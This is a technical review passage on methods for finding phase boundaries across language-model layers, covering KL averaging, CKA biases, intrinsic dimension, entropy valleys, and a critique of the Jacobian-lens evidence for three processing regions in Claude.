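Most published curves are means over many tokens, and a few tokens can dominate the mean because KL divergence has no upper limit. Suppose that at layer 30, 95 of 100 tokens have a forward KL of 0.1 and the other five are at 15, giving a mean of 0.85. If layer 31 brings those five down to 0.1, the mean falls by 88 per cent, which looks like a phase change, but the median stays at 0.1. With Jensen–Shannon divergence, each of the five could contribute at most 0.69 to the sum.

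The median has the opposite problem, since it would hide a layer that is essential for only 5 per cent of tokens. Plotting several percentiles, or the curves of individual tokens, avoids both errors. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over many tokens may hide effects on particular kinds of token.

Hu reports both the mean and the median of the settling depth. The mean is lower than the median in five of the six models because a small group of tokens settles very early. Repetition can distort either figure. In one run of 2,048 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B fell into a loop and used only 45 different tokens, so an average over that run mostly reflects a few repeated predictions.

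Averaging also hides differences between tokens. Chen and colleagues plot the divergence for every token of an answer from GPT-OSS-120B. Words such as "and" and "is" often converge in fairly shallow layers, while the tokens after "+" or "=" and the answer itself converge much later. The answer "13" converges earlier once it has appeared in the text. In the vision-language study, important content words, such as "boy" and "standing", often change abruptly in the deep layers, well after the average boundary at layer 18. The mean curve would therefore suggest an earlier transition for a text with many function words than for a list of equations, even in the same model.

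A divergence is a sum over the vocabulary, so researchers can check which tokens contribute to it. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* broke down the Jensen–Shannon divergence between predictions made with and without information about the user's identity. In the high-divergence cases it inspected, the top 20 tokens accounted for more than 90 per cent of the divergence, and these tokens were the beginnings of content words associated with that identity. The same breakdown at a bend in a layerwise curve would show whether the layer changed the relevant candidates or only moved probability among thousands of unlikely tokens.

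## Similarity and dimension measures between layers

All the distances between predictions depend on a lens. Researchers can avoid choosing one by using the hidden states directly to measure how similar two layers are or how many directions a layer's hidden states occupy. These measures don't use the unembedding, but their results can depend on a few unusual texts or tokens.

### What CKA compares

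To compare two layers with linear CKA, a researcher runs the same n texts through the model and collects one vector per text from each layer. The vectors form the rows of two matrices, X and Y. After subtracting each column's mean,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An equivalent recipe is to take the inner product of every pair of texts at each layer, which gives two n × n tables, and to compute the cosine between the tables. CKA therefore compares how the texts lie relative to one another, and the two layers need not have the same number of coordinates. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced it for comparing neural networks.

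Rotating all of a layer's vectors together, multiplying them by the same number or shifting them by the same vector doesn't change the score. Stretching some directions more than others does, as does moving the vectors of only some texts.

CKA is unaffected by rotation, so it does not detect representation drift that consists only of rotation. In the earlier example of a hidden state that turns by 3 degrees per layer, the logit lens showed a jump at layer 15, but the CKA between any two layers is exactly 1. CKA is therefore a useful complement to a lens, but a high score doesn't show that the layers in between did nothing. In this example, their rotation allowed the output matrix to decode the answer. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) also warns that high CKA does not make one layer a copy of another.

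### Blocks from steady change

Researchers usually plot the CKA of every pair of layers as a heatmap. A bright square on the diagonal is a block of similar layers, and its edge looks like a boundary.

A different kind of rotation can produce such squares. Suppose the hidden state is a single number that mixes two unrelated properties of a text, its length a and its tone b, both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Layer l stores cos(3°·l)·a + sin(3°·l)·b, so layer 0 holds only the length, layer 30 holds only the tone, and each layer rotates the mixture by 3 degrees. With one number per text, the CKA between layers l and m is their squared correlation, cos²(3°·(l − m)).

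| Layers apart | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 18 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.997 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0 |

A researcher who saves only layers 0, 3, 6, 24, 27 and 30 gets scores of at least 0.90 within each group of three and at most 0.35 between the groups. The heatmap shows two clean blocks because of the gap in the sampling. The colour scale can also create apparent blocks, even with all 31 layers present. If every score above 0.75 has the same colour, any eleven consecutive layers form a solid square, including layers 0 to 10, 5 to 15 and 20 to 30. Steady change produces a band of constant width along the diagonal, whereas the width changes abruptly at a real edge.

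Steady growth is harder to spot, because it produces blocks with real corners in a CKA heatmap even when every layer is included and the colour scale is fair. Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates, one for length and one for tone. The length coordinate keeps a variance of 1, while each layer makes the tone coordinate 26 per cent larger, so its variance rises from 0.001 at layer 0 to 1,000 at layer 30. CKA is at least 0.995 between any two layers from 0 to 10, and between any two from 20 to 30, but only 0.20 between layers 10 and 20. Although every layer applies the same multiplication, the heatmap shows two blocks, which meet at layer 15, where the variance of tone overtakes that of length.

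### A few points can decide the score

CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the data vary most. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that the effect of disturbing one of these directions (a principal component) grows with the square of its variance, so a component with ten times the variance counts a hundred times as much. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) reports a test on an image classifier that removed components starting with the weakest, in which CKA had an average detection threshold of 99 per cent. A layer could therefore discard a great deal of information that a probe would need without lowering the CKA score much.

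A single text can have the same influence. Take 1,000 texts whose hidden states have 100 independent coordinates of variance 1, and two layers that arrange these texts in unrelated ways. The layers' CKA is about 0.09. If one text's hidden state is 20 times the usual length at both layers, CKA rises to about 0.9, although the layers still arrange the other 999 texts in unrelated ways. If the two layers are instead identical except that this one hidden state is 20 times as long in one of them, CKA falls from 1 to about 0.27.

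Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derived the limiting case. Leave a fraction ρ of the texts in place, with ρ at most one half, and move all the others by the same vector. As the distance grows, the CKA between the original set and the altered one approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · |mean of the unmoved vectors|² / (average of |x|²) · √PR

The participation ratio (PR) is (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal components. It roughly counts the directions with substantial variance. A single outlier corresponds to ρ = 1/n, since only relative positions matter. In the example with 1,000 texts, the limit is about 0.01.

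Davari and colleagues also trained a small image classifier to match CKA heatmaps they chose while preserving its outputs. Its accuracy was 85.9 per cent initially, 85.5 per cent after they made all layers as similar as possible, and 85.4 per cent after they made them as dissimilar as possible. Heatmaps in the shape of a Christmas tree and a carrot gave similar accuracy. In the network with uniformly similar layers, training had pushed part of one image class far from everything else, much as the theorem suggests. So the heatmap does not determine what a network can do. It is less clear how often this matters for networks that were not trained to manipulate CKA scores, and the researchers say that some of these transformations may not arise in many applications.

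*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) examines large image classifiers, trained in the ordinary way, whose similarity heatmaps show a big block of similar layers. Throughout the block, a small group of test pictures with the same background colour, blue in one training run and white in another, had far longer hidden state vectors than the rest. Leaving out the 10 per cent most dominant pictures removed the block in all three runs of one network, and in one run leaving out 1 per cent was enough. Only the test data changed, so the block cannot mean that these layers treat ordinary pictures alike. It does reflect a real, strong response to a background colour that many layers pass on.

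In language models, the counterpart is the hidden state of a text's first token, which can have an extremely large norm. If a researcher computes CKA over all token positions, the layers where this norm is large will form one block, separate from the layers before and after, and that alone would be enough to produce three phases. The same caution applies to CKA between Jacobian-lens vectors, which is part of the evidence for three regions in Claude.

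Low similarity scores can mislead too. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise lowers the CKA between otherwise identical representations. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) constructs pairs of networks that compute the same function while their CKA tends to zero, only because units are duplicated.

### How many texts are enough

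The two unrelated layers in the example scored 0.09 rather than 0 because the usual formula is biased. For random, unrelated vectors with d coordinates and n texts, the expected score is roughly d/(n + d). With 4,096 coordinates, this is 0.98 for 100 texts, 0.80 for 1,000, 0.29 for 10,000 and 0.04 for 100,000. This bias alone can therefore make a heatmap from a few hundred prompts bright everywhere. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a debiased version that removes this effect and ranges from −1 to 1.

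Real hidden states vary in far fewer than 4,096 directions, so the bias is smaller than these figures. But the number of directions changes with depth, so the bias inflates similarity scores most in the layers whose states spread across the most directions. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models stabilized at about 10,000 images. That may not carry over to language models, since *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) reports that the effect of sample and feature numbers on the variance of CKA differs widely between settings.

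### Two ways to count dimensions

The other measures describe one layer at a time. Matrix entropy is −Σ p(i) · ln p(i), where p(i) is each eigenvalue of XXᵀ divided by the sum of the eigenvalues. Its exponential is a form of effective rank. It equals 4 if the vectors spread evenly over four directions, and about 1.2 if one of the four has 97 per cent of the eigenvalue total and the others have 1 per cent each. The participation ratio gives similar results for these two cases, 4 and 1.06.

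Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent quantities needed to describe the data locally. Researchers estimate it from distances between neighbours. In an evenly filled d-dimensional cloud, the number of points within a distance r grows as r to the power d, so the 2k-th nearest neighbour is typically 2^(1/d) times as far away as the k-th. This ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.07 in ten and 1.035 in twenty. The estimate depends on k, because noise inflates it in small neighbourhoods and curvature in the data distorts it in large ones.

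Rotating or uniformly rescaling the vectors changes none of these numbers. Shifting them all by the same amount changes matrix entropy unless one subtracts the mean first. Stretching a strong direction lowers the effective rank, while stretching a weak one raises it until that direction starts to dominate. Stretching doesn't change the true intrinsic dimension, but it can affect the estimate by changing which points are neighbours. Effective rank and intrinsic dimension can also differ greatly on the same data. For example, points along a curve that winds through 100 coordinates have an intrinsic dimension of 1 and an effective rank of up to 100.

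### A peak in intrinsic dimension

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, measured intrinsic dimension in five models with 32 layers and about 7 billion parameters each: Llama 3, Mistral, OLMo, OPT and Pythia. They used 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections and kept only the last token's hidden state. Intrinsic dimension rises to a peak that starts around layer 6 or 7 and is mostly over by layer 20, except in OPT, where the peak lasts from about layer 17 to 23. All five models have a second, usually smaller peak near the final layer. They conclude that the models go through a phase transition rather than refining their representations gradually.

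When they shuffled the words, the dimension stayed low at every layer, so neither the architecture nor the mix of words can account for the peak. They also report that untrained models have no peak, based on a series of Pythia checkpoints, but the earliest checkpoint they list had already trained for 512 of 143,000 steps. For two of the three text collections, they measured this checkpoint with k = 4 and the later ones with k = 32 or 64. Halving or doubling k barely changed the curves of fully trained models, but these values differ by a factor of 8 or 16. The growth of the peak over later checkpoints is a safer finding, and it also suggests that the peak reflects something learned.

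Probes give some idea of what the peak marks. Their accuracy at detecting two swapped words, or a noun that doesn't belong in the sentence, is highest within the peak, while sentence length becomes harder to decode. Probes trained on shuffled labels stay at chance. In OPT, both the peak and these changes come later, which strengthens the evidence that they are linked. Models with an earlier peak also tend to predict text better (rank correlation 0.65 between the peak's onset and prediction error), but the 15 data points come from only five models.

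These results don't show a sharp boundary. Cheng and colleagues place the end of the peak at the nearest inflection point after the maximum, but any smooth bump has inflection points, so this method can mark an endpoint even when the change is gradual. They did not intervene on the models, and they suggest removing layers as a next step.

### A valley that comes from one token

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, seem to have found the opposite. They used the hidden states of every layer as text embeddings in 32 tasks, such as classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, by 2 to 16 per cent on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. This result does not depend on any dimension measure. To explain it, they computed matrix entropy over the tokens of each prompt and found that it falls sharply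 in Pythia's middle layers, then rises again. They interpret this dip as the model compressing its input. BERT, which reads text in both directions, has no such dip, but an image model trained to predict the next patch does, so they attribute the dip to next-token training.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, trace the valley to the first token. If a prompt has 100 tokens whose hidden states are equally long and at right angles to each other, the effective rank is 100. Making the first vector 100 times longer gives it 99 per cent of the total squared length and lowers the effective rank to 1.1, even though the other 99 vectors are unchanged. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind, and in Pythia 410M it matches the measured entropy almost exactly in the middle layers.

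They also tested the explanation by deleting what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. That token's vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others, and entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In some other models the vector grows in several steps, and they had to delete all of them to remove the valley. This is strong evidence that the valley gives little information about the other tokens. It also helps explain why Skean and colleagues found a much larger entropy drop in the residual stream, after each layer's output is added, than in the outputs themselves.

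The event is still real, because the long vector affects how the model works. The same deletion stopped attention heads from directing most of their attention to the first token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues build a three-phase theory on the event, with mixing in the first 20 per cent of depth, compression up to 85 per cent and refinement after that. They suggest that middle layers are good for embeddings because of compression. The deletion experiment doesn't test this, but repeating the embedding tasks after the deletion would.

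Another measure built on matrix entropy can differ greatly from the quantity it is named after. *The Generalization Ridge* (Chang, Deng and Chen, 2025) estimates the mutual information between each layer and the correct next token in fine-tuned models, and reports that it peaks in the upper-middle layers and then declines. In GPT-2 Small, trained on an arithmetic task, the estimate falls from 0.27 at layer 10 to 0.02 at layer 12, while accuracy on familiar problems rises from 53 to 93 per cent. With thirteen equally likely answers, 93 per cent accuracy requires at least 2 nats of mutual information, so the estimate must reflect how the vectors are arranged in space more than how much information they carry about the answer. Accuracy is better evidence of a late change, since on unfamiliar problems it falls from 57 to 50 per cent over the same layers.

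### From context to prediction

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, began with interventions and then studied geometry. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B all 144 questions of the form "four months from May is". At each layer, they tried to change the answer either by shifting the hidden state of the month in the question towards another month or by shifting the last token's hidden state towards its average for another answer. Shifting the month's hidden state worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and shifting the last token's worked in the last third.

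The two interventions provide evidence about what the models use, which no similarity score can do. But they act at different positions, so one curve has to fall and the other has to rise. Once attention has copied the month to the last token, changing the original token can have no effect, and before that the last token holds no answer to change. The depth at which the curves cross is informative, as is its similarity across three models. That depth may mark where information moves between positions rather than where a new kind of computation begins. The result also comes from a single task.

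Their next test comes closer to showing a qualitative change. They took Wikipedia passages and checked whether tokens with similar hidden states lead to similar predictions. When the tokens were different words, the angle between hidden states was unrelated to the difference in predictions in early layers, but began to track it in the last third of the layers. Euclidean distance showed no stable relation at any depth. Shuffled passages showed no consistent pattern, so the relation depends on coherent text. On the months task, changing only the direction of the last token's hidden state still shifted the answer in late layers, while changing only its length never did.

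However, when every token was a full stop at the end of a different passage, both distances came to match the predictions gradually across all the layers. A researcher who used only full stops would have had little reason to report a transition.

### Rise, plateau and descent

Lombardo and colleagues base their three phases on how well the strongest lens corrections of neighbouring layers line up. They score this by the average cosine of the angles between the two sets of directions. For unrelated sets, the average squared cosine equals the share of all directions kept, so it is 0.01 when they keep 1 per cent and 0.5 when they keep 50 per cent. This helps to explain why their heatmaps lose contrast as they keep more directions.

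The score also ignores the size of the correction. Near the output, a lens has little to correct, so its correction matrix is close to zero and the matrix's strongest directions may be mostly noise. This noise could account for part of the final descent. Training two lenses on the same layer with different random seeds and measuring how well their directions agree would show how much of the descent is due to noise.

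Some evidence suggests that the phases are not purely an artefact of the search for bends. In the Qwen2.5 family, the last phase has the same number of layers at every model size, and in OLMo2 it grows only slightly. If the method were only cutting a smooth hump into pieces, the pieces should lengthen in proportion to the model's depth. The updates also become up to ten times larger in this phase. Something therefore seems to happen at a fixed distance from the output, as the jump at the last layer also suggests. Lombardo and colleagues made no interventions and describe their evidence as correlational.

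### Whether the boundaries agree

| Study | What it compares | Boundaries, as share of depth | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Last tokens of different texts | About 20% and 60%; later in OPT | Shuffled text |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | All tokens of one text | Up to 20%, and 85% | Deleting the first token's growth |
| Haim and McNamee | Effects of changing two token positions | About 67% | Interventions |
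| Lombardo and colleagues | Lens directions of neighbouring layers | About 20% and 79% | Different numbers of directions |

The peak in intrinsic dimension and the valley in matrix entropy are compatible. Intrinsic dimension here describes how much texts differ at their last token, while matrix entropy describes how much the tokens within a text differ, including a huge first token that Cheng and colleagues did not measure.

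Three of the studies put a boundary near 20 per cent of depth, but they measure two separate events, and the shared figure is an average or an upper limit over several models. Two of them disagree on Llama 3 8B, where the first token's vector grows at the very first layer and intrinsic dimension starts to rise about six layers later. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) also finds that entropy in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B drops sharply just after the first layer, then climbs to a peak around layer 27.

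The end of the peak, at about layer 20 of 32, is a better match for the switch at two-thirds of the depth. Both studies examined the last token in Llama and Mistral models of the same size. A model would plausibly finish analysing the text before its last token turns into a prediction. Nobody has yet checked whether the switch comes later in models whose peak ends later. OPT, which has a late peak, would be the obvious model to try.

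Two studies measured nearly the same thing and got different curves. Lombardo and colleagues found that the effective rank over all kinds of tokens rises early and then mostly stays level. Haim and McNamee found that the participation ratio rises and falls early for full stops, but follows broader curves, often with several peaks, for varied words. They used the same models and formula for both kinds of token, so the number of peaks depends on which tokens a researcher picks.

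## The Jacobian lens and the three regions claimed for Claude

Several measures can place a boundary at the same depth and still share a single source of error. This matters for the three regions that Anthropic researchers describe in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) numbers the model's layers from 0 to 100 by percentage of depth. In the "sensory" region, up to about layer 38, the model processes its input. In the "workspace", from there to about layer 92, it holds concepts that it can report or reason with, including ones it never writes down. In the "motor" region, the last few layers, it turns its hidden states into the next token.

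The names come from global workspace theory. In this theory, information becomes conscious in a brain when a small shared store makes it available to many specialised processes. Gurnee and colleagues claim that Claude has such a store and that it occupies a particular range of layers. The evidence is much stronger for the store than for its boundaries.

### An average of small effects

Adding a tiny vector δ to the hidden state at layer l and token position t changes the final hidden state at position t′ (the same position or a later one) by approximately K · δ. The matrix K is called the Jacobian. Each entry is the rate at which one coordinate of the final state changes with one coordinate of the earlier state.

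K differs from text to text because the layers are nonlinear. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, which gives one matrix per layer:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t) over all texts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

The Jacobian lens applies this matrix before the model's usual last step:

JacobianLens(h) = softmax(W · Norm(J(l) · h))

The product W · J(l) has one row, called a lens vector, for each token in the vocabulary. Pushing a hidden state along the lens vector for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average over many texts, to output "spider" now or later. The averaging is meant to separate a general readiness to output a word from the use of that word in one particular text.

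The logit lens is the special case in which J(l) is the identity matrix. Gurnee and colleagues object that the tuned lens, which is trained to match the final prediction, skips ahead to the answer. On a prompt where the planet Mars is the intermediate step to the answer "red", the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onwards. The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red", but gives meaningless word fragments below layer 58.

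A small example shows why the trained matrix differs from the averaged one. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is 2 when the text concerns Mars and 0 otherwise, and a later layer adds 10 to the logit of "red" whenever this coordinate exceeds 1. A linear map trained to predict the output learns a slope of 5, so it reads "red" when the coordinate is 2. The derivative is zero at both 0 and 2, because a very small change from either value doesn't cross the threshold. The Jacobian lens therefore doesn't read "red" from this coordinate. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives a similar explanation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, one of several commentaries that Anthropic invited.

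The same property can make a layer appear to contain no information. If a layer's information reaches the output only through steps like this one, the average derivative is zero, even if the model relies heavily on that information. The risk is greatest in early layers, which have the most nonlinear steps ahead of them.

Averaging across texts can also hide information. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian et al., 2026) shows that the strength of a direction in the averaged matrix is the product of three factors: the average size of its effect, and how consistent that effect is across later positions and across texts. If an effect of size 10 points in a random direction in each of 1,000 texts, its average has a size of only about 0.3. An effect of size 1 that always points the same way keeps its full size, so it looks about three times as important. In four open models,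 the pattern of strengths in the average Jacobian differed clearly from the patterns in individual Jacobians.

### What the lens finds

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt in which the model must work out a concept that appears in neither the input nor the output. The Jacobian lens found the concept most reliably on all six. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, and through most of the network its output had a higher KL divergence from the final prediction than the logit lens's output did. The researchers regard this as an advantage because they want to see intermediate steps. A large distance between this lens's output and the final prediction is therefore not evidence that the model is undecided.

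The comparison also supports the suspicion that tuned lenses fall back on a default in early layers. In the first third of Claude's layers, the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity, and the tuned lens differed from the logit lens almost entirely by the constant vector it adds to every hidden state. Its better predictions at those layers therefore came from a correction that is the same for every text.

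Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the concepts that the Jacobian lens shows by swapping one concept for another. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. They measured how strongly the hidden state pointed along the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", exchanged the two values and left everything else unchanged. The model then answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 prompts of this kind, with randomly chosen alternative concepts, Sonnet 4.5 gave the answer that matched the new concept in 70 per cent of trials.

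They ran a stricter test on 90 prompts, representing the unspoken concept by averaging hidden states, without using the lens. They then split this representation into a part that up to 25 lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 per cent, and this fell to 6 per cent when they also stopped the concept from re-entering the lens directions downstream. This is good evidence that the model stores intermediate results in directions close to the lens vectors.

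Nanda considered a simpler explanation for such results, in which "France" and "Paris" share a general French direction and the swap changes the answer directly. If so, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer should start to work at the same depth. In Claude, the intermediate swap took effect about 17 percentage points of depth earlier than the answer swap. Nanda accepts from this and other evidence that a store of intermediate concepts exists, but is not convinced of all the more detailed claims about its properties.

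### Six measurements from one matrix

The case for three regions starts with a CKA heatmap. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens vectors of every pair of layers and found a block covering roughly the first third of the model, a long middle block and a small block at the end. They then plotted several other quantities by layer:

| Measure | Before about layer 38 | Layers 38 to 92 | Last few layers |
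|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the model's next token | Near zero | Slow rise | Steep rise |
| Excess kurtosis of token scores | Near zero | High | Lower |
| Persistence of the top token | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
| Effective dimension of lens vectors | Small | Much larger | Larger still |

Excess kurtosis measures how far a few tokens' scores stand out from the rest. It is zero if the scores follow a bell curve. If one token out of 50,000 scores 20 standard deviations above an otherwise bell-shaped distribution, excess kurtosis is about 3. Persistence, or autocorrelation, measures how often the same token ranks first at nearby positions, compared with how often this happens when the positions are shuffled. Effective dimension is the share of the hidden state's dimensions needed to capture most of the variation among the lens vectors.

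A sixth measure, occupancy, counts the lens vectors in use. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt each hidden state from lens vectors, adding one at a time until another lens vector helped no more than a random vector would. The median count is near zero in the first third of the layers and about 25 in the workspace. Related words tend to appear together, so those 25 vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only one or two of them were present at any workspace layer. Even in the workspace, the lens vectors explain at most 10 per cent more of the variance than random vectors.

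All six measures depend on J(l), so their agreement at layer 38 is not independent confirmation. CKA and effective dimension use only the lens vectors, not the model's hidden states on a particular text. If the averaged matrix stops being informative at some distance from the output, the other four measures will change too. The lens will no longer match the next token or keep the same token on top. Each token's score will be a sum of many small unrelated terms, which follows a bell curve, so excess kurtosis will be near zero. Lens vectors will describe the hidden states no better than random vectors do.

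The matrix can become uninformative quite abruptly even if every layer does the same thing. Suppose hidden states have 1,000 coordinates, the unembedding treats all directions alike, and each layer enlarges small changes by 10 per cent in one direction and shrinks them by 5 per cent in the other 999. Capturing 90 per cent of the variance of the lens vectors then takes about 530 directions at 28 layers before the output, but only one at 32 layers before it. The CKA between any two layers at least 20 layers from the output is above 0.99, while the CKA between the last layer and the one 20 layers earlier is only 0.12. Both measures would show a separate early region even though the model doesn't have one.

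Something similar may happen in Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. The blog post *an exploration of the j lens* reports the same three blocks in this model, with the first ending at layer 25, but finds that they depend on how one treats the final normalisation. Some of that step's learned gains are about 30 times smaller than others. Leaving the gains out of the lens vectors made the block pattern disappear, and removing the eight most extreme coordinates restored it. The post attributes the similarity of the early layers to directions that add a little probability to a huge number of tokens, many of which never occur in its text sample. The author calls the early block spurious in Gemma and suspects the same in Claude, but estimates that the analysis is only about 30 per cent finished. Outsiders can't repeat it on Claude.

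The persistence of the top token has its own bias. The lens averages effects over all later positions, so it favours concepts with lasting effects. Over the next 100 tokens, an effect that stays at 1 averages 1, while one that starts at 1 and halves with every token averages about 0.02. Ostrow and colleagues describe this averaging as a filter that removes fast changes. The averaging therefore accounts for part of the high persistence in the middle layers. But the lens averages the same way at every layer, so this bias is a weaker explanation for the sharp rise near layer 38.

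Which positions dominate the average also matters. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) breaks the average down by pairs of positions, using the squared size of each Jacobian. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, the effect in this analysis is concentrated at short distances and a few positions. Gurnee and colleagues built variants of the lens that count only effects on the same position, or only effects on later ones, and report that their qualitative results hold. Plotting persistence with the same-position variant would directly test how much of it comes from the averaging.

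### The cautions in the original work

Gurnee and colleagues raise several of these problems. They measured 25 evenly spaced layers and warn that this makes the blocks look sharper than they are. The layers are about four percentage points of depth apart, so a change that builds between layers 33 and 38 looks like a single step. In some models they found a more gradual transition, with smaller blocks inside the larger ones.

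They also say the effects may be artefacts of the lens. Early layers may hold nothing that the model could put into words, or they may hold such content in a form the averaged matrix can't decode. The CKA blocks do not distinguish between these possibilities.

The boundary near layer 92 has a different weakness, because the curves have to change near the output anyway. Few layers remain there, so J(l) approaches the identity matrix and the lens must converge on the model's own prediction, though the change need not be steep. Gurnee and colleagues call their placement of this boundary somewhat post hoc and say they lack a principled definition of the difference between workspace and motor representations.

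One of their experiments suggests that the difference develops inside the workspace. They used 63 sentences that imply something without naming it. One, for example, implies France by describing a trip with croissants and the Louvre. For that sentence, they asked the model to name either the country or a different one. Removing the lens vector for "France" in layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it in layers 38 to 54 hardly affected naming, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. The later workspace layers thus already behave much like the motor region, while the earlier ones have a different role.

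### Blending two countries

The best evidence for the boundary near layer 38 comes from a test that does not need the lens. Gurnee and colleagues took 40 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two country names. If e(A) and e(B) are the vectors with which the model normally represents the two names at its input, the blend is

(1 − α) · e(B) + α · e(A)

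With 16 pairs of countries, they raised α from 0 to 1 and recorded the hidden state h at the blended position in every sampled layer. They then measured how far h lay along the line from the pure-B state to the pure-A state:

share = (h − h(B)) · (h(A) − h(B)) / |h(A) − h(B)|²

The two pure states come from the same sentence, layer and position, so the share is always 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. If a layer preserved the blend exactly, the share would equal α.

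In the early layers, the share roughly follows α. From about layer 38, it is near 0 or 1 and switches between them when α crosses a threshold. In these later layers, the model seems to represent only one country, even though the input mixes both.

This result changes sharply with the mixture but more gradually with depth. Gurnee and colleagues measured the width of the switch as the change in α that takes the share from 10 to 90 per cent. A layer that preserved the blend would have a width of 0.8. The measured width falls steeply over roughly layers 21 to 42, a fifth of the model's depth, and then stays about the same, so layer 38 lies near the end of a transition.

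A constant rate of sharpening could produce part of this pattern. If every layer made the switch 10 per cent steeper, the width would fall from 0.8 to 0.31 after ten layers and 0.12 after twenty. A heatmap would show a blurred edge in early layers and a crisp one in later layers, even though no layer was special. But the width would fall fastest at the start, so a steep fall that begins only around layer 21 is some evidence that the layers after it do more of the sharpening than those before.

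An average share of one half could come from prompts whose individual shares are near 0 or 1, so Gurnee and colleagues also examined individual prompts, using the blend that was most ambiguous on average for each pair. In early layers, the shares cluster around one half. By about halfway through the model, the shares measured along the lens vectors have split into two groups, near 0 and 1. At the same depth, many of the shares measured in the rest of the hidden state are still near one half, and they split only later in the workspace. The depth at which the model seems to settle on one member of the pair therefore depends on which part of the hidden state one measures.

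The experiment supports a real change in how Claude processes an ambiguous country name, centred somewhere between layers 21 and 42. It doesn't support the boundary near layer 92, because the switch stays sharp after layer 38. It also tests only one kind of concept. If animals settled at layer 25 and professions at layer 55, the model would have separate transitions rather than a common boundary. A network without a workspace would also show this effect if it treated slightly distorted inputs as if they were clean. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, Janiak and colleagues had already found that middle layers respond to blended inputs with stable regions and sharp edges between them.

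The test gains some weight because Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, proposed it before they had the blending results. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, their commentary on a draft of the work, they write that information enters the workspace in a human brain through "ignition", a sudden, self-amplifying burst of activity. A stimulus exactly at the threshold succeeds on some trials and fails on others. They suggested presenting the model with graded stimuli and looking for such a split. After the blending results came in, they accepted that these show a quick transition to one interpretation, but they kept the heading from their first draft, which says that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

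Two further results do not rely on the lens. In the first, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the output directions of individual neurons connect to the attention weights of the next layer. Near the start of the workspace, these connections are moderately stronger than those of random directions, but they return to the random level shortly afterwards. This calculation uses only the model's weights, so it suggests something unusual happens near that depth. It is weaker evidence for a lasting change in the kind of computation, because the increase is brief and a lasting change should affect all later layers.

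The other result checks the lens's timing within the workspace. When Claude Opus 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reaches the top of the lens's ranking at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues then replaced each value in the hidden states with another, using average differences between prompts instead of lens vectors. Replacing 21 changed the answer only around layer 71, replacing 42 only around layer 79, and replacing 49 only in the last few layers. Both sets of results follow the order of the calculation. Nanda finds this persuasive but notes that, because only some layers were measured, the steps may be less sharply separated than they look. The agreement between the lens and the replacements shows that the lens works where it detects something, but not whether the early layers are really empty.

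### Results on other models

Nanda and two students repeated parts of the work on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens fitted on 25 passages. Their CKA heatmap also had blocks, but they were less clean. Nanda counts four or five bands, two or three of which overlap and make up the workspace. Qwen may be organised differently from Claude, but Nanda counted the bands by eye, and there is no agreed rule for deciding when two overlapping bands are one region.

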